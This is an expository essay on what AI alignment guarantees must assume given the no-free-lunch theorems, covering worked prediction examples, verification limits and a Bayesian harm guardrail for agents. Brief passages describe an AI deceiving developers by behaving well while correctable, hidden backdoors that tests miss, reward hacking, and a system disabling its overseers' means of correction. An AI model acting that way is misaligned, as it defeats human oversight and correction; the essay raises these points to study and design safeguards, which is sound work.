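# What alignment guarantees should assume, given the no-free-lunch theorems

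## What no-free-lunch theorems say and what an alignment guarantee is

The no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning prove that no method of learning from data does well in every logically possible world. David Wolpert published the first of them in the 1990s, and later versions also cover search and optimisation. The theorems formalise the philosopher David Hume's worry that logic does not guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

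AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Beyond good test results, some researchers want an alignment guarantee, which is a claim that a system built in a stated way will avoid a stated kind of bad behaviour in every case of a stated class, perhaps with a stated probability. The no-free-lunch theorems are relevant to such claims because a trained system extrapolates from its training when it acts in a new situation. No learning method can meet a guarantee that covers every possible world, so anyone who offers a guarantee has to choose which worlds, models, opponents or training runs it covers.

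### The breakfast example

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings, and each bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N). Before each breakfast, a predictor guesses whether the bowl will be tasty, using only the results of earlier bowls. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A predictor is a rule that fixes a guess for each of the seven pasts it might face (no bowls yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT, NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 predictors. A predictor's error in a history is the share of its three guesses that are wrong.

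The table shows how many wrong guesses each of three predictors makes. Two of them base their guesses on yesterday's bowl. On the first morning there is no earlier bowl, so they guess T.

| History | Always guess T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
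| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The mistakes fall in different rows, but every column holds the same numbers: one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The same is true for all 128 predictors, because for any given predictor, the pattern of hits and misses determines the whole history. If the pattern is hit, miss, hit, the first bowl matches the first guess. That bowl determines the second guess, and the second bowl is its opposite. The first two bowls determine the third guess, and the third bowl matches it. There are eight patterns and eight histories, and they match one to one. So every predictor makes no errors in one history, errs a third of the time in three, two thirds of the time in three, and always in one. Its average error rate is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2, the same as guessing by coin flip.

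The original theorems concern classification, where a learner sees some labelled examples and has to label the rest. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not. If the learner has seen the labels of six kinds, the other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right under one of the four, exactly one right under two, and neither under the last. Averaged over the four, its error on the unseen kinds is again 1/2.

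*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions from n possible inputs to k possible outputs. Once the outputs for m inputs are known, k^(n−m) functions still fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible output, so the data alone give no reason to prefer one output over another.

### A tie on average and a failure somewhere

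Two different claims go under the name "no free lunch", and the difference matters for guarantees.

One no-free-lunch claim is that all learners perform equally well on average if every possible world counts equally. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this to cross-validation, which scientists often use to choose between algorithms. They hold back part of the data and keep the algorithm that predicts that part best. A scientist who kept the algorithm that predicts it worst would do just as well on inputs outside the data, averaged uniformly over all possible worlds. Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not believe that the real world is a uniform draw from all possible ones. But he adds that pointing out that the real distribution is not uniform does not show which algorithm suits it.

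The other claim, which involves no averaging or weights, is that for every learner there is some world in which it fails but another learner would succeed. A standard version appears in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, and Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of it. The theorem covers any learner that labels inputs yes or no after seeing m examples, when there are more than 2m possible inputs. For each such learner, there is a world in which some predictor makes no errors, but the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

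The proof uses a pairing argument that returns below. Consider every possible labelling of 2m inputs. A sample of m examples leaves at least m of the inputs unseen. For any unseen input, the labellings can be sorted into pairs that differ only at that input. The learner receives the same data under both labellings in a pair, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Its average error at each unseen input is therefore 1/2. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error overall is at least 1/4, and under some labelling its expected error must be at least 1/4. Let q be the probability, under that labelling, that the error exceeds 1/8. The error never exceeds 1, so its expected value is at most q + (1 − q)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

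This second claim contradicts any guarantee that a method will work in every world, because one world where the method fails makes the guarantee false. The tie on average, by contrast, depends on weighting all worlds equally, and researchers dispute what it implies.

### Inductive bias, priors, average case and worst case

Data alone favour no extrapolation, so a learner that extrapolates needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one way of extending its data to unseen cases over another. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Most people would say 0, from the rule f₁(x) = x. But the rule f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three observations equally well, since the added product is zero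 at each of them, and it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations. A preference for f₁ may be very sensible, but it doesn't come from the observations, because the functions that fit them divide evenly among the 19 possible answers for 0.

Animals have inductive biases too. Ben David (2024) uses the example of rats that fall ill after eating. They are innately inclined to suspect the food's taste and smell and to ignore noises they heard during the meal, so they don't have to consider every possible cause.

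Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the theorem also rules out learning the right bias from experience, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one fixed function on the same 19 numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. If the original population contained every function in equal shares, the survivors of days with 4, 8 and 11 are no better prepared for a new number. One in nineteen of them survives the fourth day, the fraction expected by chance. Selection can strengthen a bias already present in the original population, but it cannot create one.

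A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, held before seeing the data, that makes an inductive bias explicit. A method's average case is its expected performance under some prior, and its worst case is its performance in the least favourable world of a class. The breakfast table shows the difference. Under the uniform prior, "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" both have an average error of 1/2. Suppose instead that steady weeks are likelier, with probability 1/4 each for TTT and NNN and 1/12 for each of the other six histories. The average error of "same as yesterday" then falls to 7/18, and that of "opposite of yesterday" rises to 11/18. Their worst cases don't change, because each method still has a history in which every guess is wrong, and no reweighting can help while that history stays in the class. Removing NTN from the class lowers the worst error of "same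 as yesterday" from 1 to 2/3.

Safety researchers often care about the worst case. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) describe the search for worst-case safety guarantees as a game against an ideal adversary who always finds the worst case.

### The form of a guarantee

An alignment guarantee fits the following sentence:

*For every case in class C, a system built by method M avoids behaviour B with probability at least 1 − δ.*

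C is the scope of the guarantee. Its members may be worlds, models, opponents or training runs. Safety claims often leave C unstated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only in the same operating conditions, which are C in this example. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the conclusion may no longer hold.

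M is everything the developers do: the data, the training, and the checks before release. B is the behaviour to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues want a formal "safety specification" to define B, but they concede that one is hard to supply. For example, a rule against actions that could plausibly harm a human needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. A guarantee can also be true but useless because B is so narrow that every method avoids it.

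δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Setting it to 0 asks for certainty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both kinds of aim under "guaranteed safety by design": systems that are certain to meet their specification, and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Whoever states δ also has to state what the chance is over. It might be the random choices made in training, the sample of training data, or the inputs that users happen to send.

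If C comes with a prior, the probability can also be taken over which world is real, which gives an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee with δ = 0.01 keeps the probability of B at or below 1% in every world in C. An average-case guarantee with the same δ allows B to be certain in some worlds, as long as their total prior probability is at most 1%.

The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters just as much. A guarantee is a claim that there exists a method which works for every case in C. Swapping the two gives the claim that for every case there exists a method which works, which is usually trivial because the method can be chosen after the case is known. In the breakfast example, each history has 16 predictors that get it entirely right, but no predictor is perfect in more than one history.

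Researchers can get this wrong in practice. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, wants to estimate, without relying on random samples of a neural network's outputs, how often the network will behave catastrophically. The first attempt at a precise conjecture in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) was roughly that for every network architecture there exists an estimator such that, for every setting of the network's parameters, there exists a short explanation that makes the estimator at least as accurate as sampling. Because the explanation is chosen after the parameters are fixed, it could simply contain the answer. ARC fixed the conjecture by requiring the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so an explanation that contains a single number is no longer enough.

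### Why an unrestricted class empties the sentence

Two models, f and g, can behave identically on every training input and differ on one unseen input, z, where f takes action a and g takes action b. In one world, a is harmless and b is an instance of B. In another world with the same training data, the reverse is true. If C is unrestricted, it contains both worlds.

Method M receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces f with the same probability p in both, and otherwise g. On input z, the system then commits B with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so no method can push δ below 1/2 for this C, and more data will not help while z stays unseen. If there are N unseen inputs, each with two possible actions, and C contains a world for every combination of harmless choices, then in some world M gets all of them right with probability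 at most 1/2^N, which is less than one in a thousand for ten inputs.

Having the system do nothing whenever it meets something new works only if doing nothing is harmless in every world in C, which is already a restriction on C.

None of this makes g likely, but a guarantee that excludes g has to state the assumption that rules it out. Something like g could also occur in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and make it cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger, so tests would show nothing wrong. ARC has made this point a working rule for its estimators, which should never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

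So every guarantee needs some assumption, but guarantees can differ in what they assume, and therefore in how they restrict C. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount the philosopher Elliott Sober's charge that Hume wrongly moved from "every inference from experience relies on some assumption" to "there is one assumption on which every such inference relies". Alignment researchers have tried five main ways of restricting C.

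C can be a prior that assigns probabilities to possible worlds, in which case the guarantee limits the probability of B under that prior. C can also be a stated set of world models, meaning mathematical descriptions of how the environment responds to a system's actions, and the guarantee then requires B to stay rare under every model in the set. In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes to seek training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they produce an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. C then contains whatever such a story could describe. If C is defined by a limited adversary, it contains only the attacks that someone with stated knowledge, access or computing time could mount. C can also be a set of training procedures that could have produced the model's weights, as in a variant of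 ARC's conjecture that covers every training algorithm and averages over its random choices.

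## Whether the theorems rule out guarantees or only unconditional ones

People accept the proofs of the no-free-lunch theorems but draw very different lessons from them. Wolpert concludes that learning methods have no formal justification without assumptions about the world, while some writers on AI safety think the theorems hardly matter in practice. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has argued that the theorems make worst-case optimality too easy to be interesting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems leave room for guarantees relative to a stated model. Their position suits alignment guarantees best, but it works well in ordinary learning partly because people can notice and fix mistakes, which they may not be able to do with a powerful AI system.

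### The sceptical reading

In his early papers on the theorems, Wolpert wrote that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Wolpert derives this kind of result from a formula for search algorithms, which has a counterpart for learning. An algorithm's expected performance is a sum over all possible problems f:

*expected performance = Σ P(f) × (the algorithm's performance on f)*

The probabilities P(f) describe the world, and the other factor describes the algorithm. An algorithm does well only if it suits the likely problems, so studying the algorithm alone cannot show that it is good. Suppose the task is to find the lowest point of a landscape. An algorithm that moves downhill beats one that moves uphill on some landscapes, but averaged over all possible landscapes, the two do equally well. Anyone who prefers the downhill algorithm has to argue that P(f) favours it.

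Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, responds to the objection that real problems are not a uniform draw from all possible ones. He argues that, loosely speaking, as many priors favour algorithm A over algorithm B as favour B over A. He puts the burden of proof on whoever uses an algorithm to show that the true prior favours it. He also accepts that "free lunch" theorems show that some algorithms have an advantage in advance.

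Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform prior is not neutral, because it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It is therefore no surprise that learners tie under it. Counting priors instead of worlds raises the same problem, because the count needs a weighting too. They think Wolpert should justify his weighting, and they doubt that an objective probability distribution over possible worlds makes sense. They accept the weaker theorem that every learner fails in some world where another succeeds. That theorem alone rules out unconditional guarantees, so people who write guarantees need not settle the argument about uniform priors.

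### The dismissive reading

Some people have argued that the theorems make artificial general intelligence (AGI) impossible, so worries about it are overblown. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, replies that an AGI only has to do well in our universe, whose laws have plenty of structure to exploit. The explainer *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* goes further, saying the theorem "has basically nothing to do with AGI". It compares the theorem to guessing the next roll of a die, which is nothing like inventing technology or carrying out a plan. The theorem would be compatible even with a worldwide research system whose members think a thousand times faster than people and can clone themselves at will.

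This is a good reply to the claim about AGI. If a system designs a working vaccine, it has shown that it can, whether or not anyone knows which regularities of the world it relied on. But a guarantee covers cases nobody has seen yet, and knowing that the world is orderly doesn't tell us which regularities it has. The models f and g from the previous section, which agree on all training inputs but differ on one unseen input, can both exist in a world with perfectly stable physical laws, and those laws don't determine which model's action on that input the users would have wanted. The dismissive reading excludes random worlds from a guarantee's scope, but most of the worlds that worry safety researchers are not random.

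### Dalrymple's remark about brute-force search

AISafety.info also quotes Dalrymple's remark that under worst-case assumptions the relevant problems are "so easy it's trivial", because a brute-force search is already worst-case optimal. Suppose someone checks a million items one at a time to find the only good one. In the worst case the good item comes last, whatever order they choose, so going from top to bottom has as good a worst case as any cleverer order. The 128 breakfast predictors also tie for the best worst case, since each has a history in which it is always wrong. Dalrymple concludes that progress requires turning to average-case performance, which is harder.

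However, the best achievable worst case may still be unacceptable. Every breakfast predictor meets the standard "no predictor has a better worst case", but none meets the standard "at most one wrong guess in any history". A guarantee built on either standard is empty because the class contains every possible history.

Averaging is one way to make the comparison between methods meaningful again, and narrowing the class is another. Once the history NTN is excluded, "same as yesterday" has a better worst case than "always guess T". A third option is to measure regret, which is how much worse a method does than the best member of a stated set of alternatives. Low regret is sometimes achievable in every world even when low error isn't.

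### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that the theorems treat a learning method as a rule whose only input is data. Any such rule has a built-in bias, and one can always ask what justifies it. But many standard methods also need a model, which the user has to supply. The model may be a set of candidate hypotheses or, in Bayesian methods, a prior. Because these methods give no answer without a model, it makes little sense to ask whether they suit the world on their own. One can ask whether a method makes good use of whatever model it receives, and one can often answer that mathematically.

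Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Let F be a finite set of candidate classifiers, and let the n training examples be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Then the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most

*√( ln |F| / 2n )*

where |F| is the number of classifiers. The reasoning is fairly simple. If someone fixes a classifier in advance, its training error equals its true error on average. The method, though, picks a classifier because its training error is low, so the chosen one may look better than it is. On average, the largest such gap among the members of F is no more than the square root above. Since the chosen classifier does at least as well on the training data as the truly best one, its true error can exceed the best by no more than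 that gap, on average.

With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 2.6 percentage points. If the best classifier in F errs 5% of the time and the worst 95%, minimising training error gives an expected error of at most 7.6%, and by the same mathematics maximising it gives at least 92.4%. This holds for every distribution with those best and worst errors, which is why Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it absurd to call the two methods equally justified. They give a similar answer to Wolpert's example of cross-validation. With m candidate algorithms, a simple version of cross-validation has an expected error at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best candidate trained on half the data, whereas choosing the algorithm that predicts worst leads towards the worst candidate.

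All of this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. In some worlds, minimising training error over F still fails where another method succeeds, but the other method can be the same procedure with a different set of classifiers. If labels are assigned by coin flips over a very large set of inputs, nearly every classifier errs about half the time. The best and worst members of a modest F are then almost equally bad, so the bound is true but useless. It becomes useful only if F contains a classifier that does much better than chance, which is an assumption about the world.

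Wolpert objects that bounds of this kind fix the true function and average over possible data sets, while a real user knows the data and doesn't know the function. They also count errors on inputs already in the training data. Without an assumption about P(f), he argues, nobody can use them to support a claim about unseen inputs given the data in hand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that errors on all inputs and errors on unseen inputs are often nearly the same in practice. The point about averaging over data sets belongs to a much older dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians. This averaging matters for safety because someone who relies on such a bound is trusting that their own data set is not an unlucky one.

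Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the bound rests on an unjustified assumption, that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. The choice of F also needs its own defence, which will rest on earlier experience and further assumptions. Trying to justify those eventually leads back to Hume's original problem. They also point out that the method is much harder to separate from the model in deep learning. A developer who trains a large neural network doesn't supply a short list of well-understood candidates, and if the set of candidates is too rich, minimising training error can fail badly on new data. This is a serious limit because worries about alignment mostly concern deep networks.

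### From learning to alignment

In ordinary learning, the risk of a wrong model is tolerable because a wrong model usually produces visible errors. If no classifier in F can recognise spam, the filter lets spam through, users complain, and the developers try another F. The guarantee was only relative to F, but this feedback makes up for much of what it lacks.

Some alignment problems require only good average performance. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* considers a setting in which no single decision matters much and only large numbers of decisions add up to something important. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but the developers keep retraining it on new data and it adapts before the total harm becomes large. Christiano compares this argument to a regret bound. For some simple learning problems, one can prove such a bound for stochastic gradient descent,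 the standard way of training neural networks, but for neural networks one usually can't prove much.

The same comparison shows why the argument fails when stakes are high. A typical regret bound allows the total excess loss over T decisions to grow in proportion to √T. For a million decisions, that might mean a thousand mistakes, or one for every thousand decisions. That rate is acceptable if each mistake costs a dollar, but not if a single mistake could be a disaster. Retraining also works only if the developers still control the system after the mistake, and one possible mistake is that the system disables their means of correcting it.

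Errors may also stay hidden. An AI system that deceives its developers would have reason to behave well while they could still correct it. Every test it passed would seem to confirm their assumption that it was safe, and the first visible error might come too late for them to act. Even without deception, people can only correct errors they recognise, and they may misjudge work too complex for them to check.

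A conditional guarantee, one that holds only if its stated assumptions do, is still logically sound in such cases. But a developer needs some reason to believe the assumptions before deployment, or some way to discover that they are false while the damage is still small, because the developer can't just wait for errors and then revise them. This makes the choice of assumptions matter much more in alignment than in most of machine learning.

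### Nayebi's limits on agreement

Two papers from 2026 prove limits on alignment itself and are easily confused with the classical theorems. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a "No-Free-Lunch" principle, but its mathematics concerns communication. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, try to agree about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state in a finite set of D states. The agents start with different priors over the states, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed if, for each objective, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

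Nayebi proves that for some priors and some sets of M objectives, N agents must exchange at least on the order of M N² log(1/ε) bits under any protocol. Going from 5 objectives and 2 agents to 50 objectives and 20 agents multiplies this lower bound by a thousand. The bound applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

In the classical theorem, each learner does badly in some world where another learner does well, whereas Nayebi's lower bound describes a single case in which every protocol needs a lot of communication. The bound doesn't average over cases, so it can't be used to estimate how hard a typical case is. It also doesn't rule out agreement. Nayebi proves that rational agents can always agree within a number of messages on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). That may still be far too many, since D, the number of states, can be enormous if the states are,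 say, all possible conversations.

Nayebi also considers protocols in which agents with limited computing power learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. For any such protocol, some pair of agents with only slightly different priors needs a number of samples exponential in D before they can exchange their first message. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure used to train it, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it constructs a hard case for each protocol without showing that real tasks resemble those cases. Such a small difference in priors also barely changes the average score, so it matters for safety only if the rare states involved are catastrophic.

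Nayebi advises agreeing on fewer objectives and concentrating checks on the most dangerous parts of the state space. Researchers have not settled which small set of objectives would be enough for safety, although Nayebi has proposed one for corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to accept correction and shutdown. Agreement also does not ensure safe behaviour, since an AI could agree with people about every score and still act against them.

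### Agarwal's limits on certification

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) considers verifiers, which are procedures that classify an AI system as "aligned" or "unaligned". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties when alignment means behaving correctly over an open-ended range of inputs.

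Checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-hard, so no tractable method can do it correctly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any computer program, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure, tractable or not, can check such properties correctly in every case. Agarwal notes that current language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

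The other argument is that limited testing can force a sound verifier to reject some aligned systems. For example, a system might receive a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only when x lies between those values, so a verifier that never tests an x in that range can't distinguish them. Any n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems falls inside that gap, a sound verifier has to reject the aligned systems with thresholds in the gap as well as the misaligned ones.

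This second argument covers only verifiers that judge a system by its answers. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal's own experiment uses a method that reads a network's weights. Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of inputs, then applied interval bound propagation, which calculates limits on the output for a whole range of inputs at once. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but its limits were too loose to certify larger ones. The experiment illustrates the weakness of one fast method on a bounded set of inputs. It doesn't test the claim that finite evidence is never enough, but the argument from computation doesn't depend on that claim, so the three-way conflict remains for verifiers that have to handle every network.

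Agarwal shows that for every verifier, there is some system that it misjudges or can't judge in reasonable time. But an alignment guarantee doesn't require a verifier that works on every system. Its method M may include building a system that is easy to verify, and then a proof for that one system is enough. Agarwal mentions sorting algorithms, which people can prove correct for every admissible list, although there are infinitely many lists. An unlimited range of inputs therefore doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. These theorems leave open whether anyone can build a highly capable AI system that allows such a proof.

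Agarwal also describes what a verifier can achieve by giving up one of the three properties. Without tractability, exact solvers can verify components of moderate size. Without soundness, a verifier can only limit the probability of certifying a misaligned system. Agarwal puts current safety evaluations in this category, because they measure substitutes for alignment, such as reward model scores, and nobody has the true answers needed to work out how often those substitutes are wrong. Giving up completeness means certifying behaviour only on a bounded region of inputs, or rejecting some safe systems. This may be the most acceptable option for safety, but the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the region. Agarwal leaves open how large a region anyone could certify for a current language model, and expects that matching the region to the inputs the model will receive in use may be harder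 than the verification itself.

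## Guarantees relative to a prior over worlds

The writer of a guarantee can give possible worlds different weights instead of excluding some outright. The weights have to be unequal, because under a uniform prior the data never favour one continuation over another. The real world has stable laws and recurring patterns, while almost all logically possible worlds have neither, so a sensible prior should favour realistic worlds. The usual proposal is to favour simple ones.

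### Simplicity priors and Solomonoff induction

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces this proposal to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham, who advised keeping only the simplest. A simplicity prior keeps every theory but gives the simpler ones more weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to those data, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. The new weights form the posterior.

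Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of simplicity, is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. At most about one in a million strings of a given length has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. A uniform prior therefore puts nearly all its weight on worlds with no pattern to find.

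Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every program as a theory of the data and mixes their predictions:

*ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x)*

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that program i gives to the data x, and wᵢ is the program's prior weight. The weight is roughly 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. Nobody can run the method exactly, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will ever produce more output.

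This prior assigns different probabilities to two worlds that agree on all the data so far but differ in one unseen situation. If one world follows a simple rule and the other follows the same rule with an exception, the second needs a longer program. An exception that takes 20 extra bits to describe makes its world about a million times less likely than the simpler one. More data can't change that ratio until the situation is observed, so a world with an easily described exception, such as a change on a particular date, keeps a weight that may matter when the stakes are high.

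Solomonoff induction also has a regret bound. The log loss of a forecast is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Since ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term in the sum, the mixture's total loss exceeds program i's by at most log₂(1/wᵢ). For a program 100 bits long, that is about 100 bits, however long the data continue. This bound is impressive for prediction but weak for safety, because a forecaster that gives a disaster a probability of one in a thousand loses about 10 bits when it happens. A 100-bit bound therefore permits about ten such disasters that the better program foresaw.

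### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity. To test the data, they used trained networks as compressors. If a network predicts a dataset's labels well, the labels can be stored in fewer bits, because only the surprising ones take much space. The size of the compressed labels, plus that of the compressed network and the decoding program, is an upper limit on the complexity of the labels. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard image datasets, this total was well below the size of a plain list of labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

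Vision networks trained on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged into images, did well even though the tables have no spatial structure. A bound based on compression explained most of the networks' performance. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences that short expressions can generate. Even language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple sequences.

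The bound resembles the one for a finite set of classifiers in the previous section, with complexity in place of the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every classifier h satisfies

*true error ≤ training error + √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )*

where K(h) is the length of h's shortest self-delimiting program. If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits and has a million training examples, its true error exceeds its training error by at most about 5.9 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The simplicity prior doesn't have to be correct for this to hold. A poor prior gives useful classifiers long programs and makes the bound loose, but not false. Like the earlier bound, though, it limits only average error on inputs from the training distribution. A network could meet it and still fail on every input of some rare and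 dangerous kind.

Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they ask what the complexity is relative to, and why anyone should expect it to stay low. They proved that past experience cannot supply the first bias, and success on past datasets is past experience. Goldblum and colleagues' findings therefore support a simplicity prior only for someone who already expects future data to resemble past data. Most people expect this, and it seems a reasonable assumption for a guarantee to state. The assumption is less reliable for an AI system that acts in situations its developers have never seen.

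### From a prior to a bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how to turn a prior into a safety check. When an AI agent proposes an action, a separate guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data, where one member is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. Taking the most pessimistic forecast would be safe, but a single implausible theory could then block everything. They therefore use the most pessimistic forecast among theories that are plausible enough.

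The proof assumes that the true theory is on a finite or countable list of theories and has a prior weight above zero. It also assumes that someone has specified harm and that the guardrail can compute the posterior exactly.

The easier case is independent data, where each observation is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. If the theories all describe different distributions, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, so from some point on it is the largest. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm the theory predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the largest posterior, the selected theory must predict at least as high a probability of harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger. The theorem doesn't give a time by which this happens, so a developer can't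 tell whether the bound already holds.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the true theory may never gain the most weight. For example, suppose two theories start with equal weight. The true one gives the first observation a probability of 1%, the false one gives it 100%, and their predictions are identical afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's weight drops from 50% to about 1% and stays there.

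But such bad luck is rare. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior weight never rises. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. For example, if its weight starts at 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls below 0.05%.

The guardrail for dependent data uses this fact. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set at all times. In that case, for every action the agent considers, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns is at least as large as the true harm probability.

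The guarantee covers only worlds whose prior weight is greater than α/δ. The bound holds in each of these worlds separately, not just on average across them, because the probability is only over which data the true world produces.

### A worked example

An AI system that helps run a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. Three theories of the plant have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the probability of an accident under each is 0.001, 0.02 and 0.9, respectively. The table compares four ways of combining these accident probabilities.

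| Rule | Estimated probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| Average, weighted by the posterior | 0.012 |
| Highest among theories with at least 5% of the leader's weight | 0.02 |
| Highest among theories with at least 1% of the leader's weight | 0.9 |
| Harm under the theory with the largest product of weight and harm | 0.9 |

The average is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.009 = 0.0117, and over three quarters of it comes from the third and least likely theory. Its weight of 0.01 is just over 1% of the most likely theory's weight, so it passes a 1% cut-off but not a 5% one. Bengio and colleagues compare each weight with a running total instead of the largest weight, but setting α to 0.05 or 0.01 gives the same results here.

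If the operators block any action with an estimated risk above 5%, the first two rules let the system open the valve and the last two stop it. The average suits someone who trusts the weights and can accept an accident in about 1.2% of such cases. But it gives no protection if the third theory is true, in which case opening the valve probably causes an accident.

The choice of α depends on how much confidence the operators want. Suppose each of three theories had a prior weight of 1/3. An α of 0.05 then gives a guarantee with just under 85% confidence, and an α of 0.01 gives just under 97%. For 99%, α has to be below 0.0033. With a thousand equally likely theories, 99% confidence would require α below 0.00001, and a theory with a hundred-thousandth of the total weight could block any action. Under a Solomonoff prior, where a true theory 100 bits long starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, the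 guardrail would probably block nearly everything.

Bengio and colleagues found this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose average rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 theories. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the agent "died" and the episode ended. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. A 90% guarantee in this setting requires α below about 0.0001, so the useful settings had only weak guarantees.

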